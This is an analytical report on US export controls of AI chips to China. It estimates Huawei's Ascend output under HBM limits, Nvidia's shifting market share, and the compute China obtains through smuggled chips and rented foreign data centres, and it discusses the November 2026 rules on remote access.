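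Chinese chip designers other than Huawei probably can't all get enough HBM from Chinese factories. Epoch AI assumes that they will get a quarter of CXMT's HBM in 2026. Under its other assumptions, that is enough for about 70,000 chips, each with as much memory as the Huawei 950DTs it expects that year. To reach its target, Cambricon would have to use foreign memory or make many chips with less HBM or none.

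Competition from these companies reduces Huawei's output but not necessarily China's, because CXMT's HBM that goes to Cambricon still ends up in a Chinese AI chip. Epoch AI expects other designers to take 35% of CXMT's HBM by 2028. If their chips delivered as much computing power per gigabyte of HBM as Huawei's, they would add almost half as much computing power as Huawei produces with Chinese HBM. China's total would then be about 1.5% of Nvidia's output instead of 1%.

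Alibaba may have an advantage in getting memory. It owns nearly 4% of CXMT and is one of CXMT's most important customers, according to Wang and colleagues. Cambricon could gain from Huawei's new factories, since SMIC would have more wafers for other chip designers if Huawei made its own dies.

### Whether Nvidia's unused memory could reach Huawei

A cap on Nvidia would leave memory makers with HBM that Nvidia had planned to buy. US rules bar them from selling it to China, but Google, AMD and Amazon could buy it legally. If the cap covered every AI chip from TSMC, those companies couldn't use the HBM either. Memory makers would probably switch production lines to ordinary memory, but they would still have finished HBM to sell, and smugglers could offer more for it than most legal buyers.

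Some HBM already reaches China. Wang and colleagues say that Chinese companies get it through foreign offices or partners in third countries. Some middlemen also ship partly assembled products that don't count as finished AI chips under the rules, and companies in China remove the memory and put it into their own chips. HBM manufacturers currently have little reason to risk breaking the rules, because they can sell all their HBM elsewhere. A broad cap on AI chips would give them more reason to take that risk.

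Epoch AI has calculated Huawei's output in an extreme case where it smuggles in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese factories. Output would rise from just under 1 million to about 11 million H100e, or 11% of what Nvidia would make that year without a cap. The smuggled HBM would cost more than $40 billion at a low assumed price, and Epoch AI considers the case implausible.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2028, so the smuggled memory in this case would be about 90% of Nvidia's supply. Even if that much of Nvidia's memory went to Huawei, Huawei could replace only about a tenth of Nvidia's compute, because its processors deliver much less compute per gigabyte.

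SMIC might not be able to make enough processors for even that much. The Ascend 960 uses the same process as the 950 and should be twice as fast, so it probably needs about twice as much silicon. By the wafer calculation above, 11 million of them would take about 95,000 wafers a month if 35% of the dies worked, or 55,000 if 60% did. Patel and colleagues expect SMIC to have capacity for 80,000 wafers a month in 2027, and SMIC also has to supply phone makers and other AI chip designers.

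A smaller leak is more plausible. Suppose a cap halves Nvidia's output in 2028 and a tenth of the unused memory reaches Huawei. Huawei would then make about 1.5 million H100e instead of 1 million. The extra 500,000 would replace about 1% of the 50 million H100e withheld from the market, so it would hardly affect a worldwide slowdown. But Huawei would have about 50% more to sell in China, which matters if the aim is to slow China specifically.

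In 2026, an even smaller leak, 1% of Nvidia's usable HBM, would give Huawei almost three-quarters as much HBM as it gets from Chinese factories. That would be enough for Ascend chips equivalent to about 90,000 H100s.

### What would make these forecasts wrong

CXMT could make more HBM than these forecasts assume. Wang and colleagues expect it to process about 500,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028 and to use a fifth of them for HBM. If the government made CXMT use half of its wafers for HBM, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM could rise to about 2.5 million H100e a year, only around 2.5% of Nvidia's. China would then have less memory for phones and servers, and CXMT would lose profits. Higher yields would also raise output, but Epoch AI already assumes some improvement by 2028.

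CXMT's newest manufacturing process could also help. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) reports that CXMT began mass-producing ordinary memory with it in September 2026. CXMT says the process produces at least 50% more dies per wafer than the previous one, according to Tom's Hardware. Wang and colleagues expect it to be harder to use for HBM, so the first gains will probably go to phone memory.

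Huawei is designing its own HBM, which could reduce its dependence on CXMT's stacking methods. iXBT's *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026) describes a design that Huawei will present at a chip conference in 2027. It bonds a stack of five whole memory wafers directly to a control chip, instead of running vertical connections through each layer. Its data path is twice as wide as HBM4's. If the design works well, Huawei could get more bandwidth from Chinese memory. But the wafers have to line up very precisely, and Huawei would still need a company to make them. So far only the conference programme describes the design, and it doesn't show what share of the stacks work.

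Huawei could also make more chips without HBM, as it did with the 950PR. CXMT has far more capacity for ordinary memory than for HBM, so this might be the quickest way to raise output. But these chips would be slow at generating answers, and Huawei's published plans through 2029 don't include a return to low-bandwidth memory on its main chips. New AI models that need less memory bandwidth would make such chips more useful.

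Huawei's decision to bring the 960DT forward to early 2027 adds little total compute as long as HBM is scarce. The 960 should be about twice as fast as the 950DT, but it also has twice as much memory as the 950DT's 144 GB version, so Huawei can make only half as many from the same supply of HBM. The 960PR is due to follow in the third quarter, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

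In the longer run, a working Chinese EUV machine could change the forecasts most. Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, has confirmed that China is developing one, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). A team that includes former ASML engineers completed a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025. The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims* reported in October 2026 that the prototype could generate EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. The government wants it to make chips by 2028, but people familiar with the project consider 2030 more realistic. Some outside experts doubt that China will have a commercially useful machine within ten years.

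A Shanghai company, Langdao Silex, also showed a prototype EUV light source in autumn 2026. It claims an output of more than 15 watts, while commercial machines need about 500. According to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, the company probably measures the light where it is produced, whereas ASML measures it later in the machine, after some has been lost. Western suppliers had sources of about 11 watts in 2012. A full machine also needs extremely precise mirrors, because ordinary lenses absorb EUV light, and must run reliably for long periods.

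If China started making chips with EUV machines in 2028, SMIC could print denser processors with fewer passes. SMIC would still need time to build up production, and Huawei would still need enough HBM for the new chips.

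## What happened in China when Nvidia's sales fell

China has lost access to most of Nvidia's chips since 2022, which makes it the only large test of how other suppliers respond when Nvidia's chips are restricted. Chinese chipmakers have gained a large share of their home market, but they have replaced only part of the computing power that China could have bought from Nvidia. The Chinese government has also kept out some Nvidia chips that the United States was willing to allow.

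### How the rules changed from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the United States barred Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, a modified H100 that stayed within the limits, and in 2023 the United States tightened the limits to cover the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about a sixth of the H200's arithmetic speed but can read 4 terabytes per second from memory, more than an H100. This made the H20 poor for training models but good for running them.

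H20 sales to China stopped in April 2025, when the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence for each one. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) describes the requirement as a response to DeepSeek, which had shown in January that Chinese AI was more advanced than many Americans had thought. Nvidia took a charge of more than $5 billion. In July the US government told Nvidia it would grant the licences, but by then the halt had alarmed Chinese officials, who began pushing companies towards domestic chips.

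In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The rule that followed in January required independent testing of the chips and capped shipments to China at half of what American customers received, Financial Express reports. Chinese companies had already ordered more than 2 million H200s at about $27,000 each, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, according to ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*.

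This time Beijing held up the sales. It reportedly approved 400,000 chips in January, but with conditions so restrictive that companies did not buy them, and in April the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Nvidia had yet to sell any, according to BGR's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims The Company Now Has 'Zero Percent'*. In July Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should prefer Chinese chips for inference. Several large internet companies eventually got about 10,000 each. In early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong without permission to enter mainland China, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Their combined rated arithmetic speed is about two-thirds that of all the AI chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in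 2026.

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them to China in the quarter ending 25 October. At $27,000 each, that is fewer than 90,000 H200s, so most of the chips in Hong Kong can't have been part of those sales. The day before Kress spoke, the United States had restricted Chinese companies' use of AI chips in foreign data centres.

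Nvidia can still sell weaker products in China. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of its RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. If Nvidia delivers them, its own cards will replace some of its banned chips.

### Why Nvidia's share is both zero and 34%

Published figures for Nvidia's share of the Chinese market in 2026 range from zero to 34%. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the lowest figure in an interview in May, and the market research firm IDC gave the highest (Baptista and Pan, *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*). Forecasts by the investment research firm Bernstein (ChinaTechNews, *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026) and the Taiwanese firm TrendForce (Deng, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, 2026) fall in between. An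 analyst at Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, puts Nvidia's 2025 share at 55% (The Straits Times, *Jensen Huang is back*).

| Origin | Period | Nvidia | Huawei | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | May 2026 | 0% | – | Nvidia's direct sales to Chinese customers |
| IDC | First half of 2026 | 34% | 28% | Number of AI chips shipped |
| Bernstein | 2026, forecast | about 8% | about 50% | China's AI chip market |
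| Bernstein | 2025 | about 40% | about 40% | China's AI chip market |
| Hutong Research | 2025 | 55% | – | China's AI chip market |
| TrendForce | 2026, forecast | 21%, with all other foreign suppliers | – | AI server market |
| TrendForce | 2025 | 34%, with all other foreign suppliers | – | AI server market |

Huang's claim of zero market share covers only Nvidia's direct sales to Chinese customers, according to Exame's *Nvidia zerou participação no mercado chinês de aceleradores de IA, diz CEO* (2026). It was roughly true of Nvidia's data-centre chips in May but false by October, because of the $2.4 billion of Hopper sales. It also leaves out chips that reach China through other sellers. NDTV's *$3 Billion In Chinese AI Projects At Risk After Nvidia CEO Resigns* describes a Reuters review of more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, contracts and company documents. Reuters found projects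 worth over $3 billion that already ran on restricted Nvidia chips or planned to use them. That total includes buildings and power systems, and some of the chips may never have arrived.

IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips and 572,000 Huawei chips in the first half of 2026. It didn't specify the Nvidia models or whether it included smuggled chips. Few of the Nvidia chips can have been H200s, because Nvidia had barely begun shipping those by the summer. Most were probably weaker products that the export rules allow, chips sold through middlemen, or both. A buyer who needs to train a large model would get much less from these chips than Nvidia's 34% share suggests.

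Bernstein's 8% was a forecast for 2026, already circulating that January. IDC's later count suggests it was too low, at least by number of chips.

The estimates for 2025 differ almost as much. The Chinese site 凤凰网's *出口管制埋下伏笔！黄仁勋离职前英伟达已遭遇国产芯片冲击* (2026) also gives Nvidia 55%, and Huawei 20.3%, without citing a source. But the growth rates IDC reported imply that Nvidia had about 64% of shipments in the first half of 2025 and Huawei about 16%, so 55% and 20% are plausible for the full year.

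Huawei's Eric Xu said in September 2026 that Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China, though he conceded that Nvidia's share is hard to measure, ServerNews reports. His claim conflicts with IDC's count for the first half of the year, but he may be right by revenue. Huawei's AI chips brought in $7.5 billion in 2025, and the company expects about $12 billion in 2026 from existing orders, according to a Financial Times report that Reuters could not verify, summarised in CNA's *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year*. The 2026 figure averages $3 billion a quarter, more than Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China even in the quarter to October. But the RTX Pro order alone is worth almost three times Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for the year, so Nvidia could regain first place with graphics cards.

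The revenue also suggests that Huawei sells mostly cheap chips. If Huawei makes the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects, $12 billion is $8,000 per chip, far below the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumed for the 950DT. Half of the expected chips are the slower 950PR, which may explain much of the difference. Huawei might also be using some chips in its own cloud business instead of selling them.

### How much of the lost compute China replaced

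Other suppliers have more than made up for Nvidia's decline in China, measured by number of chips. IDC's figures imply that Nvidia shipped about 1.21 million chips to China in the first half of 2025 and 533,000 fewer in the first half of 2026. Other suppliers' combined shipments rose by about 640,000 over the same period, so the total rose by about 5%.

Whether other chips made up for the lost Nvidia performance depends on the measure of performance. If the missing Nvidia chips were all H20s and Huawei's roughly 270,000 additional chips were all 910Cs, Huawei alone would have replaced the lost arithmetic more than twice over, adding more than 210,000 H100e compared with about 90,000 from the H20s. But it would have replaced only about 40% of the lost memory bandwidth, adding less than 0.9 million terabytes per second compared with about 2.1 million from the H20s. The lost bandwidth mattered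 more to companies that had bought H20s to run models.

A comparison with 2025 also understates what China has lost, because American rules had already shrunk the market by then. The replacement rate depends on what China would have bought if both governments had let Nvidia sell freely, which can be roughly estimated from orders or market size. Chinese companies ordered more than 2 million H200s, or about 2 million H100e. Huang values the Chinese AI chip market at $50 billion, which would buy 1.25 million B300s at $40,000 each, or about 2.9 million H100e.

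Huawei shipped roughly 580,000 H100e in 2025, based on Patel and colleagues' chip counts, and Epoch AI expects it to ship 880,000 in 2026. IDC's market shares imply that the next four Chinese designers together ship about two-thirds as many chips as Huawei. If their chips are as fast as Huawei's, which is uncertain, they add about 600,000 H100e. The table shows how much of each hypothetical Nvidia purchase these amounts would replace.

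| Chinese supply counted as replacement | Share of 2 million H200s | Share of $50 billion of B300s |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's growth from 2025 to 2026 | 15% | 10% |
| All of Huawei's output in 2026 | 44% | 31% |
| All five designers' output in 2026 | 74% | 51% |

The last row is an upper limit because it is calculated as if Chinese designers would have sold nothing had Nvidia been free to sell. In fact, Huawei was selling Ascend chips before the controls began, and Chinese buyers are short of chips from every source. Counting only Huawei's growth since 2025 leaves out other designers' growth and any effect the restrictions had before 2025, but it includes growth that would have happened anyway. A replacement rate of 10–30% for 2026 seems most plausible, though this is a judgement.

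Prices also suggest that much of the gap remains. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier, according to one of CNA's sources. H200s are scarce elsewhere too, because Nvidia has moved production to newer chips. But the price of using older Nvidia chips has risen much less outside China, where H100 rents rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026. Chinese buyers would probably not pay three times as much for a chip from 2023 if Huawei could supply enough of a good substitute.

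### The argument for keeping China on American chips

Nvidia argues that restricting its sales strengthens its competitors. It warned in the paper it gave the US government that "Huawei production and sales will soar" if Nvidia stayed out of China, according to The Wire China. Huang has since said that giving up the whole Chinese market has "largely backfired".

Brookings similarly argues that the harder it is for China to buy American chips, the more money it will put into its own, and that a shortage creates customers for Huawei. It also notes that Huawei has sold phones and other devices across Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. If Huawei's AI chips become nearly as good as Nvidia's, customers in those regions will have a reason to choose Huawei for their data centres as well. Brookings therefore wants American companies to sell China highly capable chips, though not their best.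 It doesn't estimate how much faster Huawei advances when China can't buy them.

*The biggest fear in the AI race* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that White House officials used this reasoning when they approved the H200. They expected that Chinese developers who kept using Nvidia chips would keep writing software for CUDA and put less effort into alternatives. The officials planned to sell these developers chips about 18 months behind the best available. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst quoted in the article, says the United States controlled technology exports this way for decades, selling older products abroad so that foreign customers had less reason to develop their own and American companies earned money for research.

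The officials also didn't expect Chinese firms to seriously threaten American cloud companies abroad, partly because too few H200s would reach China. This conflicts with their other expectation, because that number would also be too small to keep most Chinese developers on CUDA or take much business from Huawei.

Critics reply that Huawei is much weaker than Nvidia claims. McGuire calculated that even 800,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2025 would have had only 5.3% of the processing power of Nvidia's output that year. Gregory Allen, an export-control specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, objects to comparing numbers of chips because having many chips doesn't make a company competitive. Lennart Heim asks why Huawei would have gone to TSMC for millions of dies if it could make that many itself. He adds that Huawei's 950PR falls short of even Nvidia's H200 because its memory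 is slower.

McGuire and Allen also say Nvidia owes much of its lead to export controls. The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC's 7-nanometre process, and later rules limited the machines that Chinese factories can buy. Allen told Semafor that Huawei's chips are "lousy" because of these controls. In the same interview, he was confident that Nvidia would sell many chips to China. He was right that Chinese companies wanted the chips, but Beijing kept most of them out.

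These replies show that Huawei is far behind, but not whether it is catching up faster than it would have if Nvidia could sell freely. Banning chip sales gives Huawei customers, while restricting chipmaking machines limits what it can make for them. A government could restrict the machines and still allow chip sales, roughly as the Trump administration tried to do in early 2026. So even if the machine controls work, that doesn't show that banning chip sales helps. Heim himself says there are good arguments against export controls and complains that Nvidia didn't make them.

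### Whether losing Nvidia helps Huawei

Restrictions on Nvidia could help Huawei by guaranteeing it customers, bringing in money for research, giving its factories more practice and pushing programmers to improve its software.

Xu says Huawei lacks the capacity to meet demand even within China, so it isn't planning a large expansion abroad. Its 2026 production target for the 950PR falls short of demand, and the chip's price has reportedly risen by about 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. The Straits Times reports that SMIC is running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. If Beijing had let in the 600,000 H200s from Hong Kong, some of Huawei's customers might have cancelled their orders, but others in the queue would probably have bought those Huawei chips. For the next year or two,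 memory supply and factory yields will limit Huawei's output, so extra demand will mostly raise its prices.

Demand matters more for new factories, which take about two years to build and much longer to pay for themselves. An investor who expects Nvidia to return to China in 2028 has less reason to build one. CXMT might also need a guaranteed buyer before it expands production of high-bandwidth memory, because it makes more profit on ordinary memory. Restrictions that look permanent could therefore raise Chinese output around 2029, even if they add almost nothing in 2026.

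The money from AI chips is less important to Huawei than Nvidia's argument implies. Huawei's total revenue was recently $126 billion a year, according to ChinaTechNews, so the $7.5 billion from AI chips in 2025 was about 6% of it. Huawei spent about as much as that $7.5 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, before most of the AI chip money came in. It could evidently pay for expansion from its other businesses, and the Chinese government also supports the industry. Even if Huawei put a fifth of the additional $4.5 billion it expects in 2026 into research, the $900 million would help but probably wouldn't decide whether it succeeds.

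Thompson's worry that American companies lose research money also has little support at present. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in profit in the quarter to October 2026, and the licensed Hopper sales to China made up about 2% of its revenue.

Chip factories also improve with experience, as engineers find the causes of defects and more of the chips work. But extra orders add experience only if the factories make more chips, and Huawei's suppliers are already making about as many as they can. An invented example shows how small the effect might be. Suppose costs fall by 20% each time Huawei's total past production doubles. Huawei shipped about 1.3 million Ascend chips in 2024 and 2025, and 1.5 million more in 2026 would bring the total to 2.8 million. If Nvidia had taken a fifth of Huawei's orders for 2026, the total would be 2.5 million, and Huawei's costs would be about 4% higher. SMIC also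 gains experience from making Huawei's phone processors, a market in which Nvidia doesn't compete.

The restrictions have probably helped Huawei most in software, because better software requires no extra wafers or memory. DeepSeek gave Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access to its V4 model so that engineers could adapt it to Ascend chips. DeepSeek's later work on V4.1 Flash increased that model's output on the 950DT by more than doubling the number of chips would have. Once DeepSeek publishes such code, other companies can build on it and keep using it even if Nvidia returns.

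HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design arm, says software used to be the main obstacle for Ascend and that this has changed in the past 18 months. It has an obvious interest in saying so, and Epoch AI still considers CANN years behind CUDA. But Nvidia and the White House officials have a good case on this point, because the work at DeepSeek is real and a company that could buy as many Nvidia chips as it wanted would have had much less reason to do it.

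### What earlier embargoes did

Economists have found that cutting off foreign goods can build up a domestic industry. In *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (2018), Réka Juhász studied Napoleon's blockade of British trade, which forced British goods onto longer routes through southern Europe. Northern France therefore lost much more of its access to British cotton yarn than the south did. Juhász found that French regions where the cost of trading with Britain rose more also built more mechanised spinning capacity. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the cost increase added about as much capacity per person as the average region had when the blockade ended. The better-protected regions still spun more cotton decades later.

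W. Walker Hanlon's *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (2015) studies what happened when the American Civil War cut Britain's supply of American cotton. British manufacturers turned to Indian cotton, which was lower quality and harder to process. Hanlon used patent records to show that inventors then developed more machinery suited to Indian cotton. The new machines made Indian cotton so much more useful that its price relative to American cotton recovered to its pre-war level, even though it was now relatively more plentiful.

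French spinners already had access to the machines they needed and mainly lacked protection from cheaper British yarn. Huawei has plenty of protection but can't buy the best machines or enough memory, so Juhász's result probably overstates how much a ban on Nvidia's sales would raise Huawei's output. Much like the cotton manufacturers Hanlon studied, Chinese AI developers had to switch to an inferior input and have improved their methods to get more out of it.

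### Beijing's own policy

The Chinese government would probably favour Huawei even if the United States dropped all its restrictions. In December 2025, as Washington was opening the market to the H200, the Financial Times reported that China had given its AI companies a list of approved hardware suppliers that included Huawei and Cambricon but not Nvidia, according to BGR. Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reports that officials also considered requiring companies to buy Chinese chips in a set ratio to H200s. For most of 2026, Nvidia had US approval to sell H200s and Beijing's import controls were the main obstacle, so Huawei's growth that year is poor evidence of what American restrictions do on their own.

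The two governments' policies are hard to separate, though, because each responds to the other. Chinese officials became more determined after Washington stopped H20 sales in 2025, and Xu's main selling point is that nobody abroad can cut off the supply of Ascend chips. American restrictions have made that argument more convincing to Chinese companies that would otherwise have preferred Nvidia. Lifting the restrictions for a year doesn't undo this, because buyers who have seen the rules change several times will still want a domestic supplier.

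American officials interpreted Beijing's reluctance to import H200s as evidence that such sales would slow China's chip industry, and Chinese officials do seem to believe that. But Beijing can refuse the chips, so Washington can't keep Chinese companies dependent on CUDA by permitting sales. Nvidia can sell only as many chips as Beijing wants, which in 2026 was a small number for training, where Huawei is weakest. That is close to the best arrangement for China, because it gets help with its hardest task while its companies keep buying Huawei's chips for everything else.

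### What a few months' head start would be worth

In the long run, the argument depends on how much American restrictions speed up Huawei's move to mass production. In Epoch AI's deliberately optimistic forecast, Huawei's output grows from about 1 million H100e in 2028 to at least 12 million in 2030, or about 3.5-fold a year. At that pace, reaching mass production three months sooner would increase its 2030 output by about 36%, or 4.4 million H100e.

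China's orders for 2 million H200s equal about 9% of the compute Nvidia is expected to make in 2026. If China had bought the same share of Nvidia's expected output in 2028, it might have bought about 9 million H100e. If Nvidia made no more in 2030 than in 2028, a three-month head start for Huawei would replace about half of the Nvidia compute China lost in 2030, and a one-month head start about 15%. Nvidia's output will probably keep growing, which would lower both figures.

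Nobody has measured the head start, and it could be close to zero if machines and memory remain the limit. It also wouldn't restore the computing time Chinese developers lost from 2026 to 2029. Someone who wants to slow China for three years can therefore accept a longer head start than someone worried about the 2030s.

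## Smuggled chips, foreign data centres and older hardware

A Chinese company that can't legally buy new Nvidia chips can buy smuggled ones, rent chips in another country, or keep its old ones running for longer instead of switching to Huawei. Smuggling and renting can weaken a ban on sales to one country, but not a worldwide cap, because smuggled and rented chips are part of Nvidia's total output. Keeping old chips in use can reduce the effect of both restrictions.

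### How much compute smugglers bring into China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100e of Nvidia chips into China by the end of 2025. That was about 3% of the world's AI compute but roughly a third of China's. The table compares the yearly estimates with Huawei's output. Huawei's output is calculated from Patel and colleagues' chip counts, assuming that a 910B, which has one die, is half as fast as a 910C.

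| Year | Smuggled Nvidia chips (H100e) | 90% range | Huawei's output (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 | about 200,000 |
| 2025 | 480,000 | 189,000–1.3 million | about 580,000 |

In 2025 smugglers therefore supplied about four-fifths as much compute as Huawei, with about a third as many chips. Roughly half of the smuggled chips were Blackwells, and all run CUDA, so their buyers avoid the trouble Chinese developers have had training on Ascend. In April 2026 Epoch AI reported that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute, but that comparison leaves out smuggled chips. If they are included, Nvidia was probably about level with Huawei in 2025, or still ahead.

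The estimate depends on a few large cases. Publicly alleged smuggling totals almost 300,000 H100e, nearly 90% of it from two cases. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Some of the missing chips may never have reached China. But Epoch AI assumes that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, and the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

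Trade records offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the difference were all AI servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, it would be about 180,000 H100e, so a total of several hundred thousand is plausible.

Investigators have since broken up several large smuggling operations, so the volume of smuggled chips may have fallen in 2026. If it stayed at 480,000 H100e, it would replace 17–24% of the 2 to 2.9 million H100e that China might have bought that year without restrictions. H200 server prices have tripled in mainland China, which suggests that smugglers aren't keeping up with demand.

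A ban can hold back a company that needs 100,000 chips without stopping a laboratory that needs ten from buying smuggled ones. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and found that the controls caused shortages but didn't end the military's access. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026.

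### Renting chips in another country

A Chinese company can use Nvidia chips without importing them by renting them in a foreign data centre, for example in Malaysia. It sends its data and code there over the internet and downloads the trained model's weights. TechSpot explains that this was legal for years because US rules barred exports of the best chips to China but let non-Chinese operators in permitted countries buy them and rent them out. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concludes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Chinese companies probably rent some chips in the United States too, but Washington can more easily gather intelligence on them there.

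Rented compute is harder to estimate than smuggled compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at about 2.7 million H100e, including estimated use of Western clouds, and a cross-check based on how much compute Chinese AI work needs gave 2.8 million. According to Epoch AI, China had obtained about 1.2 million H100e through legal purchases and its own production by the end of 2025, and 660,000 through smuggling. Subtracting these from the 2.7 million would leave a little over 800,000 H100e of rented chips, about 30% of the total. This is only a rough indication, because the figures come from different researchers and may not cover the same dates. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated that renting abroad could provide about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after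 Nvidia fallout*.

### The rules of 16 November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued rules meant to end most of this renting. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any foreign data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is tiny compared with the computing power of a leading developer such as the American company xAI, which had the equivalent of around 660,000 H100s at the end of 2025.

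According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rules count several linked sites as one data centre, so operators can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over them. The limit also covers customers elsewhere who train models for a Chinese company. Operators that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if an operator starts using them for such customers.

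To curb smuggling, the rules now also require a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. American companies that meet reporting requirements can receive the chips without one. Separate requirements apply to the United Arab Emirates.

Some access will remain. The Commerce Department will decide on licences for data centres with Chinese customers case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Systems used only to recommend products or content are exempt, which may help ByteDance and other social media companies. The rules cover exports and transfers abroad, so they appear not to apply to data centres inside the United States. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to restrict access through cloud services, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to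 advanced SI chips*.

China's Commerce Ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later, the ministry extended its suspension of a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, which chipmakers need, so it could retaliate effectively. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) interprets the extension as meant to preserve the trade truce. It also reports that President Trump had just helped Jensen Huang, a vocal opponent of strict export controls, return as Nvidia's chief executive. Enforcement could therefore be weaker than the written rules suggest.

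Chinese developers have already reported delays. Z.AI is behind schedule on its next main model, and Moonshot, which makes Kimi, warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). These companies have a reason to stress the damage while Washington is still taking comments on the rules. But lenders are also cautious. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) describes delays, extra reviews or missing lenders for four loans totalling $7.8 billion, though nobody had reported a cancelled deal.

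Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips and may move up to half of that. Half of $4.5 billion would buy about 112,000 Ascend 950DTs at $20,000 each, more than a third of the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Even if Tencent could get that many, their combined 8-bit arithmetic speed would be less than half that of the B300s it could have bought for the same money.

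Chinese chipmakers already can't meet demand, and the November rules make it harder for Chinese designers to use TSMC and Samsung. TSMC has suspended some of these designers' advanced orders. According to one of AsiaOne's sources, Tencent expects its total spending to be lower in 2027 than in 2026, which suggests it doesn't expect to replace everything it loses.

### Where the chips go instead

The November rules could free a large number of Nvidia chips for buyers outside China. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that they could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). At $40,000 per B300, that revenue represents 2.5 to 3.6 million H100e, or roughly three to four times what Huawei is likely to make in 2026. This figure probably overstates what Chinese customers would have rented, because data-centre revenue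 includes networking equipment and the rules may also delay sales to other customers.

Nvidia's Colette Kress told investors that the rules wouldn't reduce total revenue because customers elsewhere were already waiting for chips such as Rubin. She had an interest in reassuring them, but TSMC's full order books and rising rental prices support her claim. If she is right, the ban moves millions of H100e to other countries and leaves the world total unchanged. Each chip that goes to an American developer instead of a Chinese one widens the gap between the two countries by two chips, because one country gains a chip and the other loses one.

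Nvidia is less able to redirect chips it has already made for China. When the United States stopped H20 sales in 2025, Nvidia had little hope of selling its remaining stock elsewhere, because customers outside China could buy better chips. The 600,000 H200s stuck in Hong Kong in November 2026, equivalent to about 3% of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025, were also unusable while they were there. A sudden ban can therefore temporarily reduce the world's usable compute, even though Nvidia sends later chips to other customers.

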